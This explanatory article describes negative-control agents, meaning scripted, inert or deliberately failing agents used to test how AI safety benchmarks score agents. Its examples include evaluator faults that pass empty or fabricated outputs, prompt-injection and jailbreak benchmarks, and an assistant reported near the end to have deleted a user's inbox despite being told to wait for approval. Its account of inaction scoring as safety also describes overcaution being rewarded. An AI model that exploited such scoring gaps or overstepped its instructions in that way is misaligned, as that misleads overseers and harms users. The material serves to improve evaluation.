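# Negative-control agents in AI safety benchmarks: testing an evaluator with agents known to fail

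## What is a negative-control agent, and why would a benchmark need one?

A negative-control agent is an AI agent, or a simple program standing in for one, that researchers know in advance will fail the requirement a benchmark scores. Researchers run it to test the scoring. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as an email account or a database. A safety benchmark gives agents a series of tasks and scores how safely they behave. If an agent built to behave unsafely gets a good safety score, the scoring is most likely at fault, and the same fault may have raised other agents' scores too. The idea comes from laboratory science. Most AI papers call such an agent a trivial agent, null model, known-answer control or model organism.

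### The parts of an agent benchmark

Suppose a company wants an AI office assistant to read email, look up records, book meetings and write to suppliers. The assistant must never send customer data outside the company. The company builds a benchmark of 100 tasks to choose between candidates.

A task is one job, such as answering a supplier who asks about a delivery date, together with its instructions and a criterion for success. The environment is everything the agent can read or change while it works, here a mock mail server, a calendar and a database of invented customers. The agent is a model together with its harness, the software that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both. The same model may leak more or less information in a different harness.

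Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can end a run by telling the customer that it booked the flight even though the database contains no reservation.

The evaluator produces a verdict on the run. It can be a rule (such as a search of outgoing mail for customers' names), a check of the environment's final state, or a judge model, which is a language model that reads the trajectory and scores it. Anthropic calls the evaluator a grader, and software testers call it a test oracle. The aggregate score combines the verdicts. The company uses the share of the 100 tasks in which the assistant sent no message containing customer data to an outside address.

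An evaluator's verdict can be only as reliable as the evidence it receives. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of tool-using benchmarks, describes a case in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on clinical records. A tool reports that it has written an entry when it has written nothing, and the evaluator accepts the report as evidence without reading the record. The audit does not claim that the defect changed any published score, but a table of scores would not have revealed it.

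Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure, which they call task validity. The evaluator should return a positive verdict if and only if the agent succeeded, which they call outcome validity. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Those benchmarks measure capability, but the same conditions apply to safety if "keeps the rule" replaces "succeeds". A control agent tests both conditions together, because its makers already know whether it keeps the rule and need only check that the verdict matches.

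### Controls, and a confusion of names

A technician can test well water for bacteria by spreading some on a dish of nutrient gel and waiting for colonies to grow. If none grow, the water may be clean, or the gel may be unable to support growth. So the technician prepares two more dishes. The positive control gets water containing live bacteria, and if no colonies appear on it, the gel is useless. Colonies on the negative control, which gets sterile water, mean that bacteria have come in from somewhere else, perhaps the technician's hands. The well water result is reliable only if both controls turn out as they should.

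"Positive" and "negative" refer to the result a test should give, so the label depends on what the test is for. An office assistant scripted to leak customer data in every task is a negative control for an evaluator that scores safety, because the assistant should score low. If the same evaluator is treated as a leak detector, the same agent and trajectories become a known positive, because they contain the leaks the detector should find. Work on evaluators often uses the language of detection. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) treats evaluators as "behavioral detectors", and *CatchBench* (2026), which tests methods for catching agents' failures, keeps an inventory of positive controls.

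A negative-control agent is a reference agent that researchers know in advance will fail the scored safety requirement, so a sound evaluator must give it a bad score. A positive-control agent is one they know will meet the requirement and which must therefore get a good score. "Negative" and "positive" here refer to the expected safety score.

The term "oracle" is similarly confusing. Software testers use it to mean the evaluator, but the "oracle solver" that Zhu and colleagues recommend is a positive-control agent, a program that solves the tasks automatically and so helps to show that the task set-up is correct. Anthropic's guide gives much the same advice but uses the term "reference solution" for a known working output. If that output passes every grader, the task has a solution and the graders accept it.

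### Why ordinary models' scores cannot check the evaluator

Suppose two candidate assistants, built on different models, both score 95. If the evaluator catches every leak and raises no false alarms, each assistant leaked in five tasks and the company can choose on price. But if the evaluator searches only the text of messages, and one assistant tends to attach spreadsheets, that assistant could have leaked in the text in five tasks and by attachment in 45 others and still scored 95. To tell these situations apart, the company would need to know how often each assistant really leaked, which is what it built the benchmark to find out.

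More models do not help, as a little algebra shows. Let *f* be the share of tasks in which an agent really leaks and *s* the share of those leaks that the evaluator flags, and leave false alarms aside. Then

score = 100 × (1 − *s* × *f*).

A score of 95 could mean that a model leaks in 5% of tasks and the evaluator catches every leak (*f* = 0.05, *s* = 1), or that it leaks in half the tasks and the evaluator catches a tenth of the leaks (*f* = 0.5, *s* = 0.1). Testing more models doesn't settle which, because each one adds an unknown *f* along with its score. An agent that leaks in every task has *f* = 1, so its score is 100 × (1 − *s*), and the company can calculate *s*, at least for the kind of leak this agent commits. The company can measure the false-alarm rate in the same way with an agent that never leaks.

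Some evaluators in use have this kind of blind spot. In *BTS-AgentBench*, Kim and Lee (2026) built pairs of runs in which one agent met an obligation and the other broke it, while everything the official evaluator reads stayed the same. Three pairs came from the airline tasks of τ³-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In one, the compliant agent refuses a cancellation that the policy rules out, and the other agrees to it. In another, the violating agent skips a check of the customer's membership. Three more pairs came from ToolSandbox, which tests tool use in conversation. In these, the compliant agent asks for a missing detail, such as the user's city, and the other asserts one without support. All twelve runs got full marks. Kim and Lee selected the six pairs as counterexamples, so they prove that the gap exists but don't show how often it matters. Their count of obligations is a better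 indication of that. The main score covers 20 of the 112 obligations they found in the τ³ airline tasks and 209 of the 268 in ToolSandbox, though such counts depend on how one divides a task into obligations.

The problem is older than language-model agents. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) cites a robot controller whose only outputs were full on and full off. It matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, but that style of control can do damage on physical hardware.

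An evaluator can be flawed even if current models don't exploit it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab that leave a shortcut to the score open, and reports that several agents completed such tasks by doing the work. It concludes that a benchmark's validity cannot depend on current agents declining to take an available shortcut. An agent built to take the shortcut shows whether the evaluator rewards it, without waiting for a model that takes it unprompted.

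Controls can also reveal that a bad result is misleading. During the development of *CatchBench*, an early evaluator excluded the true location of each fault from the answers it would consider, so every method scored zero. The developers could tell this was a bug because they had included an oracle whose correct score they knew, and it scored zero too. With only ordinary methods, they might have concluded that the benchmark was hard.

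Researchers can instead examine a run to determine the correct verdict on it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four evaluators on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. It holds that testing whether an evaluator measures policy compliance first requires a reference for compliance, and it uses human labels as that reference. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compares its judge model with rule-based checks and with labels from human annotators who had not seen the judge's verdicts. In 92.5% of 360 trajectories, the judge and the rules agreed on whether the agent had done its task.

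Labels of this kind cover model behaviour that nobody designed, which is an advantage over controls. They also take work to produce, and a high rate of agreement can mislead when violations are rare. If an assistant leaks in five tasks out of 100, an evaluator that never flags anything agrees with perfect labels 95% of the time. *HarnessRisk* guards against this by also reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and was 0.83 on the same comparison. With a negative-control agent, researchers can produce as many violations as they want and know the right verdict beforehand, but they get only the violations that somebody thought to build.

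### The kinds of control agent

Four kinds recur:

- An inert agent takes no action or returns an empty reply.
- A constant-answer agent gives the same answer to every item, whatever the item says.
- A scripted violator follows a fixed program that breaks the rule at a chosen point in the task.
- A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known bad behaviour, by prompt or by training, so that they can study it; Anthropic tried out Bloom, its tool for generating behavioural tests, on models of this kind.

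Inert and constant-answer agents need only a few lines of code and no language model. Scripted violators take more work because someone must decide what a violation looks like in each task. They also break the rule the same way every time, whereas a model organism varies its wording and timing as an ordinary model does. But with a model organism, there is some doubt about whether it misbehaved in a given run.

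Scripted violators and model organisms produce artificial failures, which someone has scripted, prompted or trained into an agent. A natural failure is one that an agent shows without anyone having built it to. Kim and Lee planted 446 violations in trajectories for their own benchmark. The scorer flagged every one and accepted all 104 valid controls, but they note that these counts do not estimate its accuracy on runs that models generate naturally.

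### What the office assistant's controls should score

The company writes two reference agents for its benchmark. The compliant agent is a script that follows a correct, human-checked sequence of actions for each task. It finishes the work without sending out any customer data. The leaking agent does the same work but also emails a customer's record to an outside address in every task. The compliant agent should score 100 and the leaking agent 0.

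| Compliant agent | Leaking agent | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | The evaluator separates these two behaviours |
| 100 | 30 | It misses the leak in 30 tasks |
| 93 | 0 | It raises a false alarm in seven tasks |
| 100 | 100 | It registers no leak at all |
| 0 | 0 | It flags every run |
| 0 | 100 | Someone has reversed the verdict in the code |

That heading includes "likely" because the control itself can be at fault. If the leaking agent scores 30, the mail server may have rejected its message in 30 tasks, so no data left the company and the evaluator was right. Someone has to read those trajectories to find out. If a compliant agent scores 93, the evaluator might be treating a subsidiary's address as an outside one. Or the seven failed tasks might be impossible to do within the rule, for example because they ask the assistant to send a customer list to an outside printer. In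 that case the script wasn't compliant on those tasks, and the company should rewrite them.

Scoring faults that penalize good work can have large effects. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed the bugs and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Some of the gain may have come from the new harness, but a single run of a reference solution rounded to two decimals would have exposed the rounding fault.

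An inert assistant is harder to place in the table. It sends no messages, so it leaks nothing and scores 100. If the company takes the score to mean only the share of tasks without a leak, 100 is correct and the inert assistant is not a negative control. If managers take the score to mean that the assistant can do their office work safely, the inert assistant fails that requirement and its 100 is a fault. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of fault in τ-bench, where a do-nothing agent passed tasks. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) handles this ambiguity in its benchmark of economic decisions by excluding runs without an action from the violation rate. It reports their share separately, as a measure of abstention rather than safety.

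## How does an agent known to fail reveal a fault in the scoring?

When the leaking office assistant emails a customer's record to an outside address, its score should drop. For that to happen, the mock mail server must record the message, the evaluator must read the server as the assistant left it, and the verdict rule must count the message as a violation. The failed task must also remain visible in the average over 100 tasks. The violation can be lost at any of these stages. Because the company scripted the leak, it knows what each stage should contain and can check them in order until it finds one that is wrong.

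### Where a failure can disappear

Some environments never record the agent's action. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents resist instructions planted by attackers. According to its documentation, one of AgentDojo's calendar tools emails every participant the agent adds to a meeting, but the tool contains no code that could send an email. If the office benchmark used such a tool, an assistant could put customer data in a meeting's description and invite an outsider, and an evaluator that searches outgoing mail would find nothing. In MedAgentBench, no change to a clinical record is ever saved, although the tool reports that it is. Published success rates on tasks that require such changes range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, but because no model changed a record, the rates measure whether the models sent requests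 with the right content.

Researchers can expose this loss with a scripted violator, provided they also inspect the environment themselves. They run the script, open the mail server and look for the message. An inert agent cannot expose the loss because it leaves nothing to record.

An environment can also allow an act that it should refuse. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's line and bills for it. The documentation requires the line to be active, but someone had commented out the check. The auditors changed the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks to suspend the line before adding data and resume it afterwards. The evaluator gave all 1,120 runs full marks. When the auditors repaired the tool so that it refused to add data to a suspended line, the evaluator failed all 1,120.

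The original reference solutions never top up an inactive line, so running them could not have revealed the fault. A control has to take actions that trigger it. The auditors built one such sequence of actions by hand for each task, and these sequences don't show how often real agents would trigger the fault.

The evaluator may read the environment's state at the wrong moment, even if the environment records everything correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced such a fault, which had raised a set of scores by almost 29 percentage points. An inert agent is well suited to finding this fault because it changes nothing, so its final database must equal the starting one. If it passes a task that requires a change, either the evaluator read some other state or its rule is wrong, and researchers can tell which by checking what the evaluator read.

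A verdict rule can also ignore a failure that is there to be seen. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and scored each run as the product of two checks:

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>.

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one the correct actions would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, such as a refund amount. An agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm has broken the shop's policy, but it can still get *r* = 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the rule as fast to compute and already hard for the models of the time. To expose the fault, a scripted violator must reach the correct database while breaking the policy, as the violating agents in Kim and Lee's pairs did.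 An inert agent would not expose it, because it would fail most tasks and make the rule look sound.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of control matters. They tested the scoring program of their earlier benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. They gave the program three prepared submissions, each with the same tidy activity log. The correct records scored 0.987, and so did 2,345 rows of invented ones. An empty file scored 0.648.

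The program compared the number of rows with the number the submitter had declared, but never compared the rows with the true records. In a related test, correct records with a contradictory self-report lost 0.398. A developer who had tried only the empty file would have seen it score well below the correct records and might have thought the scorer was too generous but basically working. Only the fabricated file showed that the scorer was not checking the data.

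The empty file's score of 0.648 also shows how averaging hides failure within a single run. The program added up marks for six qualities and gave the empty submission marks for a good log. Averaging over several runs can also hide failure. Zhang and colleagues later scored eight models against the true records and had each model do the whole job itself. GPT-4o averaged 0.805 although some runs scored zero, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924 and never scored below 0.787. On one task, GPT-4o succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. In the other 16, it kept requesting a page that didn't exist and then submitted no data.

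The company can test its average with an agent that follows the compliant script in 99 tasks and leaks in one. The agent will score 99, and the evaluator will have judged every task correctly. If a single leak would rule an assistant out, the company has to report the number of leaks or the worst result alongside the average.

### Eight checks for an evaluator

Chen treats the evaluator as software that needs its own tests, and wrote eight for τ-bench's reward function. To run them, a tester must be able to create a fresh environment for a task, take a signature of the database and call the evaluator. The signature is a hash, a short string computed from the database's contents, so databases with different contents will almost certainly have different signatures. The tester must also know which part of the program contains the evaluator, to insert faults into it.

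Five of the checks are state invariants, which must hold whatever the task is:

- INV-1: a call to the evaluator leaves the graded state unchanged.
- INV-2: two calls on the same environment give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- INV-3: the verdict does not depend on the order in which the harness scores the runs.
- INV-4: if the evaluator hits an error partway through, it restores the state and lets the error surface.
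- INV-5: after the session ends, the environment still holds the state the agent left, and nothing has added further actions to the record.

The remaining three are known-answer controls, which test whether the verdict is right:

- CTL-1: a run that accomplishes nothing must fail, and so must a run in which the agent states the required outputs without making the required changes to the database.
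- CTL-2: the reference solution must pass.
- CTL-3: an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must pass.

CTL-1 therefore uses two negative-control agents, and the other two controls use positive ones. The invariants can't replace the controls, because an evaluator that gives the same wrong verdict every time and doesn't change the database satisfies all five invariants. The invariants are still needed, because an evaluator can return the right verdict on every control and leave the database in a state that misleads the next program to read it.

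### Putting faults into the evaluator

Chen broke the evaluator and ran the eight checks on it to measure what they would catch. Software engineers call this fault injection, or mutation testing when the faults are small changes to a program's code. They normally break the program to see whether its tests detect the fault, but Chen broke the code that decides whether a test has passed. *SSCBench* (2026) also injects faults into τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, but it alters what the agent observes.

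Chen wrote 21 faulty variants in seven classes and ran each on three targets: τ-bench's retail and airline domains and a small synthetic domain built for the purpose. This gave 63 combinations of variant and target. If a variant behaves exactly like the original on a given target, there is nothing to detect, so Chen first compared their behaviour on a set of probes. The probes separated 57 combinations from the original and left six unresolved. The checks caught 54 of the 57, or 56 of all 63 if the unresolved ones are included. They raised no false alarms on the repaired evaluator.

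| Fault in the evaluator | Separable combinations | Checks that caught at least one variant | Check that no other could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5, CTL-1, CTL-2 | CTL-1 |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | 9 | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5, CTL-2, CTL-3 | INV-4 |
| Fails to restore the list of recorded actions | 9 | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5 | None |
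| Gives verdicts that depend on scoring order | 9 | INV-3 | INV-3 |
| Always passes | 9 | CTL-1 | CTL-1 |
| Ignores the database | 7 | CTL-1 | CTL-1 |
| Rejects alternative spellings | 5 | CTL-3 | CTL-3 |

Only CTL-1, the do-nothing control, caught evaluators that always pass or that ignore the database. An evaluator that always passes doesn't need to touch the database, and its verdicts never change, whatever the scoring order. It also passes the reference solution and the alternative spelling, as CTL-2 and CTL-3 require. Exposing an evaluator that passes everything takes a run that should fail, however many positive controls the benchmark includes.

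CTL-1 needs its second run to catch an evaluator that ignores the database. Suppose a task requires the agent to tell the customer a refund amount. This evaluator would fail a silent agent because the amount is missing from its messages. But it would also pass an agent that states the amount and refunds nothing, revealing the fault.

All three misses, one on each target, involved the same variant, an evaluator that hides its own errors. Chen groups it with evaluators that always pass, but CTL-1 did not catch it. INV-4 should have caught it, because that check makes the evaluator fail partway and then checks for the error. But the variant suppressed the error, so INV-4 recorded the test as "not applicable" instead of as a violation. A summary by class would have hidden these misses, because the checks caught at least one variant of every class on every target.

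Chen made up the faults behind these figures and does not offer the figures as a detection rate for unknown faults. Whether injected faults resemble real ones is a separate problem. Such results also depend heavily on whether the test inputs trigger the fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reports a similar experiment on a program that checks benchmark tools against their documentation. The checker gave a scorable result on 44 faults injected into real tools and caught 11 of them. In 29 of the 33 misses, a rule covered the fault, but no test input made the faulty tool behave differently.

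The range of targets is also narrow. The retail and airline domains share one scoring implementation, so Chen tried the method on AppWorld, an independently built agent benchmark, but could not get it to work. CTL-2 needs the final state that a reference solution produces. AppWorld creates that state only inside its own run loop, and an outside harness could not rebuild it from the recorded calls. The same problem made three of 21 held-out tasks falsely appear usable. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. Developers who want outsiders to audit their evaluator would have to provide a way to obtain the reference state.

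### The fault in τ-bench

The fault that Chen found needs two programs to do damage. It works like this:

1. The session ends, and τ-bench's reward function takes a hash of the database as the agent left it.
2. The function resets the database, replays the reference solution in it and takes a second hash.
3. It compares the hashes and returns a verdict, which is correct.
4. It finishes without putting the agent's database back, so the environment now holds the reference solution's state.
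5. Chen's own harness, which scored each run separately after the session had ended, then read the environment again. It took the reference solution's database for the agent's, and the hashes matched.

τ-bench's own runner uses the verdict from step 3 and never reads the database again, so the fault does not affect the scores it produces. Chen describes the problem as an integration failure, in which the unsafe side effect belongs to τ-bench and the second reading to Chen's harness.

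Separate tests by Zhang and colleagues fit this account. They replayed a successful τ-bench trajectory through the released reward function, and it scored 1.0. When they corrupted one database write or made a required answer wrong, it scored 0.0. So the reward function can score known cases correctly even when a harness built around it records the wrong scores. Control agents therefore have to go through the same harness, in the same order of steps, as the models whose scores researchers intend to publish.

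An agent that makes no change to the database and says goodbye is enough to expose the fault. When Chen constructed such a run, the harness recorded a database pass on the faulty path but not after the repair. INV-5 finds the fault even without the second program, because the environment no longer holds the agent's state after the session ends. When Chen reproduced the unrepaired function for the injection experiment, INV-5 flagged every task sampled in both domains. Scoring a finished run twice and comparing the verdicts would also reveal the fault. Chen recommends that developers add both tests to the automatic checks they run whenever a harness changes, since neither needs a model call or a human reader.

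By then Chen had 4,320 scored runs, from four agents on 30 retail tasks with six models simulating the customer. Chen could not repeat them because the provider offered neither a fixed random seed nor permanent model versions. But the harness had recorded every tool call, so Chen replayed the calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference solution. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results character for character. The fault could not have affected the 137 runs that had stopped at the step limit, and the replay gave all of them the same verdict as the original scoring.

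The number of database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right information in the agent's messages, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with 1,244 runs losing their pass and none gaining one. One would expect this pattern if the harness had been grading the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Rank before | Rank after |
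|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The agents' order changed because the fault raised some scores more than others. It turned failures into passes, so an agent with more database failures could gain more. Correcting the fault lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 33.6 points and Qwen3.7-Plus's by 24.5. The drop also varied by task, with a median of 19.1 points and more than 40 points on nine of the 30 tasks.

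Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led by 0.28 points, too little to establish a leader. Afterwards it was 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 15.6. The 1.2 points between the two leading Qwen models could easily be chance, so their order in the new ranking is uncertain. All four agents ran through one provider on the same 30 tasks, so the table is poor evidence about which model is best in general, but much better evidence about the harness. Anyone choosing between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus from the recorded scores would have seen a tie, and a single run by an agent that only says goodbye would have shown that the scores could not be trusted.

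## Why can an agent that does nothing score well?

An agent that does nothing passes any task whose correct final state is the same as its starting state. Zhu and colleagues found many such tasks in τ-bench, whose designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks impossible. In one example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, which the rules forbid. The agent should recognize this and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, and the evaluator passed it.

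An agent that gives only empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The empty-reply agent cannot look up a booking or read a fare rule, so a score of 35% is no evidence that an agent can do either. An agent that prints the whole database passes every task the empty-reply agent passes, plus another 2% in which the evaluator looks for a piece of database text in the agent's messages.

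These findings come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience as developers. Its items cover the tasks, the evaluator and the published report, and several guard against inert agents. The correct final state should be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to produce it. Developers should look into odd results in pilot runs, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks, and publish baselines next to their models' scores. When Zhu and colleagues tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents passed one kind of attack in every mock run because they could reach the target server directly, without attacking anything.

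In WebArena, where agents work on websites, a judge model has the same weakness. The correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and the judge accepted an empty reply as equivalent. The judge had the reply itself to check, unlike the τ-bench evaluator, which compared databases correctly but could not distinguish a refusal from silence. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault and a lenient text search together raised WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

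### Seven retail tasks or five?

Zhang and colleagues later ran an empty trajectory through τ-bench's released reward function. It passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%), whereas Zhu and colleagues' figure of 6% would be about seven tasks. The numbers probably differ because Zhu and colleagues counted tasks that the designers had made impossible, while Zhang and colleagues counted tasks that require neither a change to the database nor any particular information in the agent's messages. An impossible task can still require information. For example, a customer might ask for a refund that the policy rules out and also ask what the item cost. A silent agent would fail that task because the reward function checks for the price. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the count for the airline tasks, where the problem is much larger.

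There is less evidence for τ-bench's successors. In Kim and Lee's cancellation pair from τ³-bench, the evaluator gave full marks whether or not the agent refused, so an inert agent would probably pass that task. One task doesn't show how common the problem is in the newer versions. Running an empty-reply agent on the full set of tasks would measure that.

### Why safety scores are more exposed

Most safety rules are prohibitions, and an agent that does nothing breaks none of them, which is why the inert office assistant scored 100. In a capability benchmark, an agent usually has to achieve something to pass, so an inert agent passes only the unusual tasks in which nothing should change. The empty-reply agent, for example, got only 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

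Rules that require an action don't always catch an agent that does nothing, because many of them apply only once the agent acts. For example, if an agent must ask the customer to confirm before it returns an item, an agent that never returns anything can't break the rule. An inert agent breaks only duties that apply whether or not it acts, such as a duty to tell a manager about a data breach it comes across.

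Agents that try to act and fail can also score well. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) separates capability failures from safety failures. In a capability failure, the agent calls the wrong tool, misreads a file or writes something invalid. In a safety failure, the agent is able to operate the environment and uses that ability to bring about a risky state. A low rate of unsafe outcomes can come from good judgement or from frequent capability failures.

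### AgentHarm and the safest of 18 models

AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful multi-step jobs. Each job has a list of grading criteria, and the harm score is the share of criteria the agent met, averaged over the jobs. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 44 of these jobs and subtracted the harm score from 1 to get a safety score. AgentHarm also records whether the agent refused, but that record is not used to calculate the score.

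Let *a* be the share of jobs the agent attempts and *c* the average share of criteria it meets on those jobs. Then

safety = 1 − *a* × *c*.

An agent that does nothing has *a* = 0, so its safety score is 1.00, provided that no criterion can be met by doing nothing. An agent that attempts every job but makes no progress has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, so it also scores 1.00. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt at harm counts as safe.

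Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest safety score of the 18 models compared, 0.89, so its *a* × *c* is 0.11. It may have refused 89% of the jobs and completed the rest, attempted all of them and met 11% of the criteria on average, or done something in between.

There is some evidence that Llama-3.1-8B was simply not very capable. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions planted in tool results, it produced valid output for only 116 of 300 items, the lowest share of 22 models. It scored 30.4% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing gets about 25%.

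But other weak models did badly on AgentHarm. Mistral-Nemo scored 28.0% on GPQA and only 0.35 for safety, and Mixtral-8x22B scored 33.2% and 0.24. A model can also score well without being weak, as o3-mini produced valid output on all 300 InjecAgent items and scored 0.77. Wang and colleagues also gave the models jailbreak prompts in ordinary chat, where being bad at using tools could not make them look safe. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found that models with high AgentHarm scores tended to resist those prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). So the AgentHarm score probably does reflect willingness to do harm across models. For Llama-3.1-8B, incapacity remains a plausible but unproven explanation. Its refusal rate and its score on harmless tasks of the same kind would help settle the question.

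### Paired benign tasks

AgentHarm includes harmless versions of its harmful jobs. An agent that does nothing would score 1.00 for safety but zero on the harmless jobs. The harmless jobs would also help explain Llama-3.1-8B's safety score of 0.89. If the model did well on them, it must have been refusing most of the harmful ones. If it did badly, its safety score would be at least partly due to inability.

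Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, pair every attack with a benign control. They use three situations:

- The agent summarizes a document that contains a planted instruction.
- It answers a question about one client while another client's secret is in view.
- It has permission to use one tool while a tool result tells it to use a forbidden one.

The control keeps the user's request and the permitted content but leaves out the planted material. Alpay and Alpay subtract the violation rate on the controls from the rate under attack, so an inert agent gets 0 − 0 = 0, the best possible result. They also measure usefulness on the controls by the share of expected words in the reply, with a penalty for blanket refusal, and the inert agent gets zero on this measure. Only a reader who checks both scores will notice that the agent does nothing.

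The usefulness measure can also expose an inert agent only if working agents score clearly higher on it. Alpay and Alpay tested two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on eight instances of each situation. Without any defence, the models averaged only 0.361 for usefulness, so the gap between a working agent and an inert one is small. In the summarizing task, the undefended models never obeyed the planted instruction, which could mean that they resisted it or that they were too weak to follow it.

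### The Safe Agency Score

If a benchmark publishes safety and usefulness separately, people can quote whichever number suits them. Bisconti and colleagues combine the two. In *Boiling the Frog*, an agent edits office files over a series of requests from a simulated colleague. The early requests are harmless, and a later one is risky, such as removing the human-approval step from the rules for releasing software. The attack success rate is the share of risky requests after which the file is in the unsafe state. The judge model compares the file before and after but is not given the agent's reply, so a reasoned refusal and inaction both count as a blocked attack.

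The Safe Agency Score is

SAS = *B* × max(*C* − *U*, 0),

where *B* is the share of harmless requests the agent completed correctly, *C* is the share of harmless requests on which it changed a file, and *U* is the share of risky requests on which it produced the unsafe file. An inert agent has *B* = *C* = *U* = 0, so it scores zero. An agent that does everything anyone asks has *C* = *U* = 1 and also scores zero. An agent gets a high score only by making the harmless edits and leaving out the unsafe ones.

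One agent in the study was nearly inert, though nobody had designed it to be. In the benchmark's own harness, GPT-5.3 Codex had an attack success rate of 23.1% and a Safe Agency Score of 68.5%. When Bisconti and colleagues moved it to the Codex harness, its attack success rate fell to 3.8%, the lowest in their comparison. By that measure alone, it would have looked like the safest agent in the study. But its Safe Agency Score fell to 0.6%, because in that harness it hardly ever made the harmless edits either.

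An idle agent and a reckless one can both score zero. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored zero and carried out 92.9% of the attacks, so readers also need the attack success rate to tell the two apart.

There may also be a problem with *C*. Dividing each published score by *C* − *U* gives *B*, which is at least 0.96 for all eight models that scored above zero, so almost all the difference between models comes from *C* − *U*. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex each completed about 99% of the harmless requests by this calculation, but Haiku changed a file on 65.0% of them and Codex on 91.9%. Both received the same requests, so either Codex often made unnecessary edits, or the evaluator passed Haiku on requests that needed an edit it didn't make. In the first case, the score rewards edits whether or not they are needed.

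### Counting inaction separately

Developers can also exclude runs without an action from the violation rate and report them separately, as *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* does. An inert agent then has an abstention rate of 100% and no violation rate, since there are no runs left to divide by. It can't rank first, but an agent that acts in every run and achieves nothing still can, because it never abstains or violates anything.

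Leaving runs out can also change how models compare. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of InjecAgent attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted in three ways. It was 31.9% among valid outputs, 73.7% if invalid outputs count as safe, and 12.3% if they count as successful attacks. All three figures are 87.3% for o3-mini, which had no invalid outputs. Models with less general knowledge tended to produce more invalid outputs, so the choice of rule mostly affects weaker models.

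The table applies each measure to four imaginary agents. Half their tasks are harmless edits and half are risky ones that they should refuse.

| Measure | Does nothing | Attempts everything, achieves nothing | Does everything asked | Does only the harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as 1 minus harm done | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Success on harmless tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe Agency Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
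| Violation rate when it acts | No value | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Abstention rate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A safety score alone can't distinguish the useful agent from the two useless ones. Adding the abstention rate identifies the agent that does nothing, but only measuring success on harmless tasks identifies both that agent and the one that tries and fails.

### When stopping is the right thing to do

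Penalizing every agent that stops would be a mistake. τ-bench includes impossible requests because a real airline wants its agent to refuse them. Bisconti and colleagues cite a report from an AI security researcher at Meta, whose OpenClaw assistant began deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval. An evaluator that penalized every pause would score that assistant above one that waited.

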